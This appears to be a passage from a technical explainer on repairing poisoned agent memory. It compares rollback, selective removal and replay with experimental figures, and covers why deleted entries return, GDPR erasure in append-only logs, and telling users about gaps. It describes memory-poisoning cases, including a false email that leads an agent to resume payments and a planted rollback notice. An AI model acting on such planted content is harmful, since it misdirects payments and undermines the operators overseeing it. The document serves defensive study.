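|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | 388 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective removal | 0, apart from good details in the 12 descendants | 0 | 2 |
| Replay | About 8, if the model misses 2% | 0 | 0 |

If lineage tracing misses two of the 12 descendants, selective removal leaves 390 of the later entries, two of them false. A random check of 50 entries has a 24% chance of including at least one of them. One of the two might say "Payments to Halden Freight resumed", which is enough for the restarted agent to pay the next invoice. The agent could then spread the claim again through its later summaries.

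The repair program would still report complete success, because it removed all ten descendants it found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same point about rollback in general, whose completeness is measured only over discovered descendants. A later check of the deletion would miss the same descendants if it started from the same list.

Combining the three repairs is safer. The operator restores the night 2 snapshot, quarantines all 400 later entries, and returns those whose recorded sources are all trusted. An entry with no recorded source stays in quarantine until somebody checks it or the agent rebuilds it from the originals. Some good memories come back late, but a missing link no longer lets a false one through unnoticed, although a link to the wrong source still could.

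### What a missing link costs

A few missing links can hide many descendants. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available after the repair. With 2% missing the share was 34.2%, and with 5% it was 61.8%. These figures are close to what one would expect if each item depended on a chain of 19 links, since

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17

and a single gap hides everything after it. Real memories vary in how many links they depend on, but the calculation shows why lineage that is 99% complete can be inadequate.

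Li and colleagues formally checked 5.5 million states of a scaled-down form of their protocol and found no violation in the final version. The checking also exposed a fault in an earlier version, which skipped some repairs when a transaction was cancelled. However, the checks cover only the links that the system recorded, and the system never repairs a derivation that nobody wrote down.

### How well repairs have worked in experiments

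Wang and colleagues compared several repairs on 150 constructed shopping, travel and customer support tasks. Each task had at least one memory that was poisoned, outdated, meant for another user or damaged by summarising, and these faulty memories were already identified for the repair program. After each successful repair, they loaded the repaired store into a fresh process, in effect a restart, and repeated the user's last request. The fourth column below combines their two success measures.

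| Repair | Correct answer at first | Of those, wrong again after the restart | Correct both times | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% |
| Let a model choose which steps to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow the links and redo only steps that affect the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% |
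| Follow the links and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% |

The main method, in the fourth row, gave the most correct answers at first. The method in the fifth row is better for an agent that restarts, although it averaged 24 model calls per case, compared with 5.7 for the main method. Outdated entries caused many of the main method's relapses, and 78.1% of its initially successful repairs of such entries failed after the restart.

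The experiment provides little evidence about removing memories derived from a faulty one. Of 143 such memories that might have needed removal, 141 had other support, and the main method quarantined none. All the results come from single runs with GPT-4o.

Agents are less reliable when they clean up their own memory. Chen and colleagues gave agents a neutral clean-up request that didn't name the false memory. Averaged over 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, which keeps its notes in a vector database, the OpenClaw agent did both in 93.3% of cases and the Hermes agent in 24.0%, so the store alone doesn't determine how well a repair works. Good memories are safer if a program works on a copy and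 shows a person the proposed deletions before making them.

The recovery tool in Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, can preview its deletions in this way and reverse them later. Munirathinam tested it on PurgeBench, a companion benchmark with 30 hostile entries. A repair's score is

H(share of hostile entries removed, share of good entries kept) × resistance to their return

where H is the harmonic mean, so both doing nothing and deleting everything score 0. Removing all entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. Detectors that examined only the text scored 0.036. No automatic method removed hostile instructions from inside otherwise good entries without wiping the store, so the tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

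Rebuilding descendants is harder than withdrawing them. In tests on two benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 45.1% and 33.1% of the repairable descendants when a corrected source was available. When the source was gone, they rebuilt 22.4% and 5.1%. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these last two figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. In the invented case, the agent might therefore permanently lose most of the 12 descendants, including their accurate parts.

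The recovery demonstrations in MemLineage repair an action but leave the memory store unchanged. Ouyang and Hou scripted four payments. The system allowed the payment that relied only on a trusted bill, corrected two that contained an attacker's values, and refused the fourth, which was supported only by outside evidence.

In the live banking tests, the agent in its ordinary setup completed five of the six tasks with this repair. The paper gives two different figures, four and two, for the number completed when the system only blocked suspicious payments. Correcting the payment leaves the false memory in place for the next session.

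### Why deleted entries come back

Deleting an original memory leaves any copies of its content in summaries, cached answers and procedures. Zhao and colleagues deleted, corrected or replaced source items in six existing memory systems, including Mem0, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available afterwards. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

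A replica that missed the deletion can also restore the entry, and a tombstone prevents this only while the store keeps it. If the store clears tombstones after a week and the replica returns after two, the old entry can look like a new one. Zhao and colleagues separated replicas during a repair and then reconnected them. No withdrawn item became available, and the repair took 12% longer. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single check with complete lineage.

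Restoring a backup brings back data that people deleted after the backup was made. If a customer asked the agent on day 6 to erase their address, restoring the snapshot from night 2 would bring the address back. Lin and colleagues also mention this conflict between recovery and erasure. The operator therefore needs to keep a list of deletions outside the store and apply it after every restore, before the agent reads anything. The list can hold identifiers instead of the deleted text.

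A deleted memory can also return from its source. If the false email about Halden Freight stays in the inbox, the agent may read it and save the claim again under a new identifier, which a list of old identifiers won't catch. A deletion test should therefore check whether the record is gone and, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends, whether its content still influences the agent.

### Erasing personal data from a log that only grows

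An append-only log protects evidence by keeping every record, but privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can require an operator to erase someone's personal data, and hiding an entry from searches doesn't erase it. Munirathinam's format hides entries by default instead of deleting them, which preserves the audit trail, and offers permanent deletion for GDPR requests.

An operator can meet both the duty to keep a log and the duty to erase personal data if the log holds proofs and the personal data is stored elsewhere. In MemLineage, each record in the log is a hash of the entry's identifier and signature. To delete an entry, the system adds a tombstone with the identifier and the reason, and keeps the original hash. Ouyang and Hou designed this so that nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace. An operator could also use it to erase the text while keeping the log intact.

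In the small Merkle tree from the previous section, if the operator erases the text of the third entry but keeps its hash, 7, the root is still 22 and the proofs for the other entries still work. An auditor can confirm that an entry existed and see when the operator deleted it, but can no longer check what it contained.

A hash can still reveal a short text. Someone who suspects an entry read "Lena is allergic to peanuts" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the stored hash. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator erases the number together with the text. MemLineage's entries contain such a number, but they also contain a plain hash of the source data, and the operator would have to erase that hash too. Whether the remaining hash legally counts as personal data depends partly on whether anyone can still link it to a person.

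The erasure also has to cover the embedding, from which someone may be able to reconstruct much of the text, and every summary that repeats the data. The reason for deletion recorded in the tombstone must not repeat the data either. To avoid rewriting every backup, the operator can encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes the backup copies unreadable, unless a backup also contains the key.

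### Telling the agent and its users

A rollback itself breaks continuity. In the invented case, the restored agent has no memories from days 3 to 10. Without any sign of the gap, it may deny a refund it promised a customer on day 6 or repeat work it has already finished.

The operator should therefore add a notice to the part of the memory that always loads. For example, the operator could write that memories from days 3 to 10 are missing or under review, and that the agent must check the payment records before it acts on anything from that period. Users also need to know the dates so they can repeat instructions and report promises that the agent has lost. Selective removal leaves a smaller gap, but the operator should still tell anyone who relied on the removed entries.

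People also need a way to dispute the repair, because the operator may have removed a true memory or kept a false one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that a repaired memory can otherwise become an authority that nobody can inspect, just because an internal check reported success. The notice of a rollback should come through a channel that the agent can't write to. Otherwise an attacker could plant a false notice and make the agent distrust its genuine memories.
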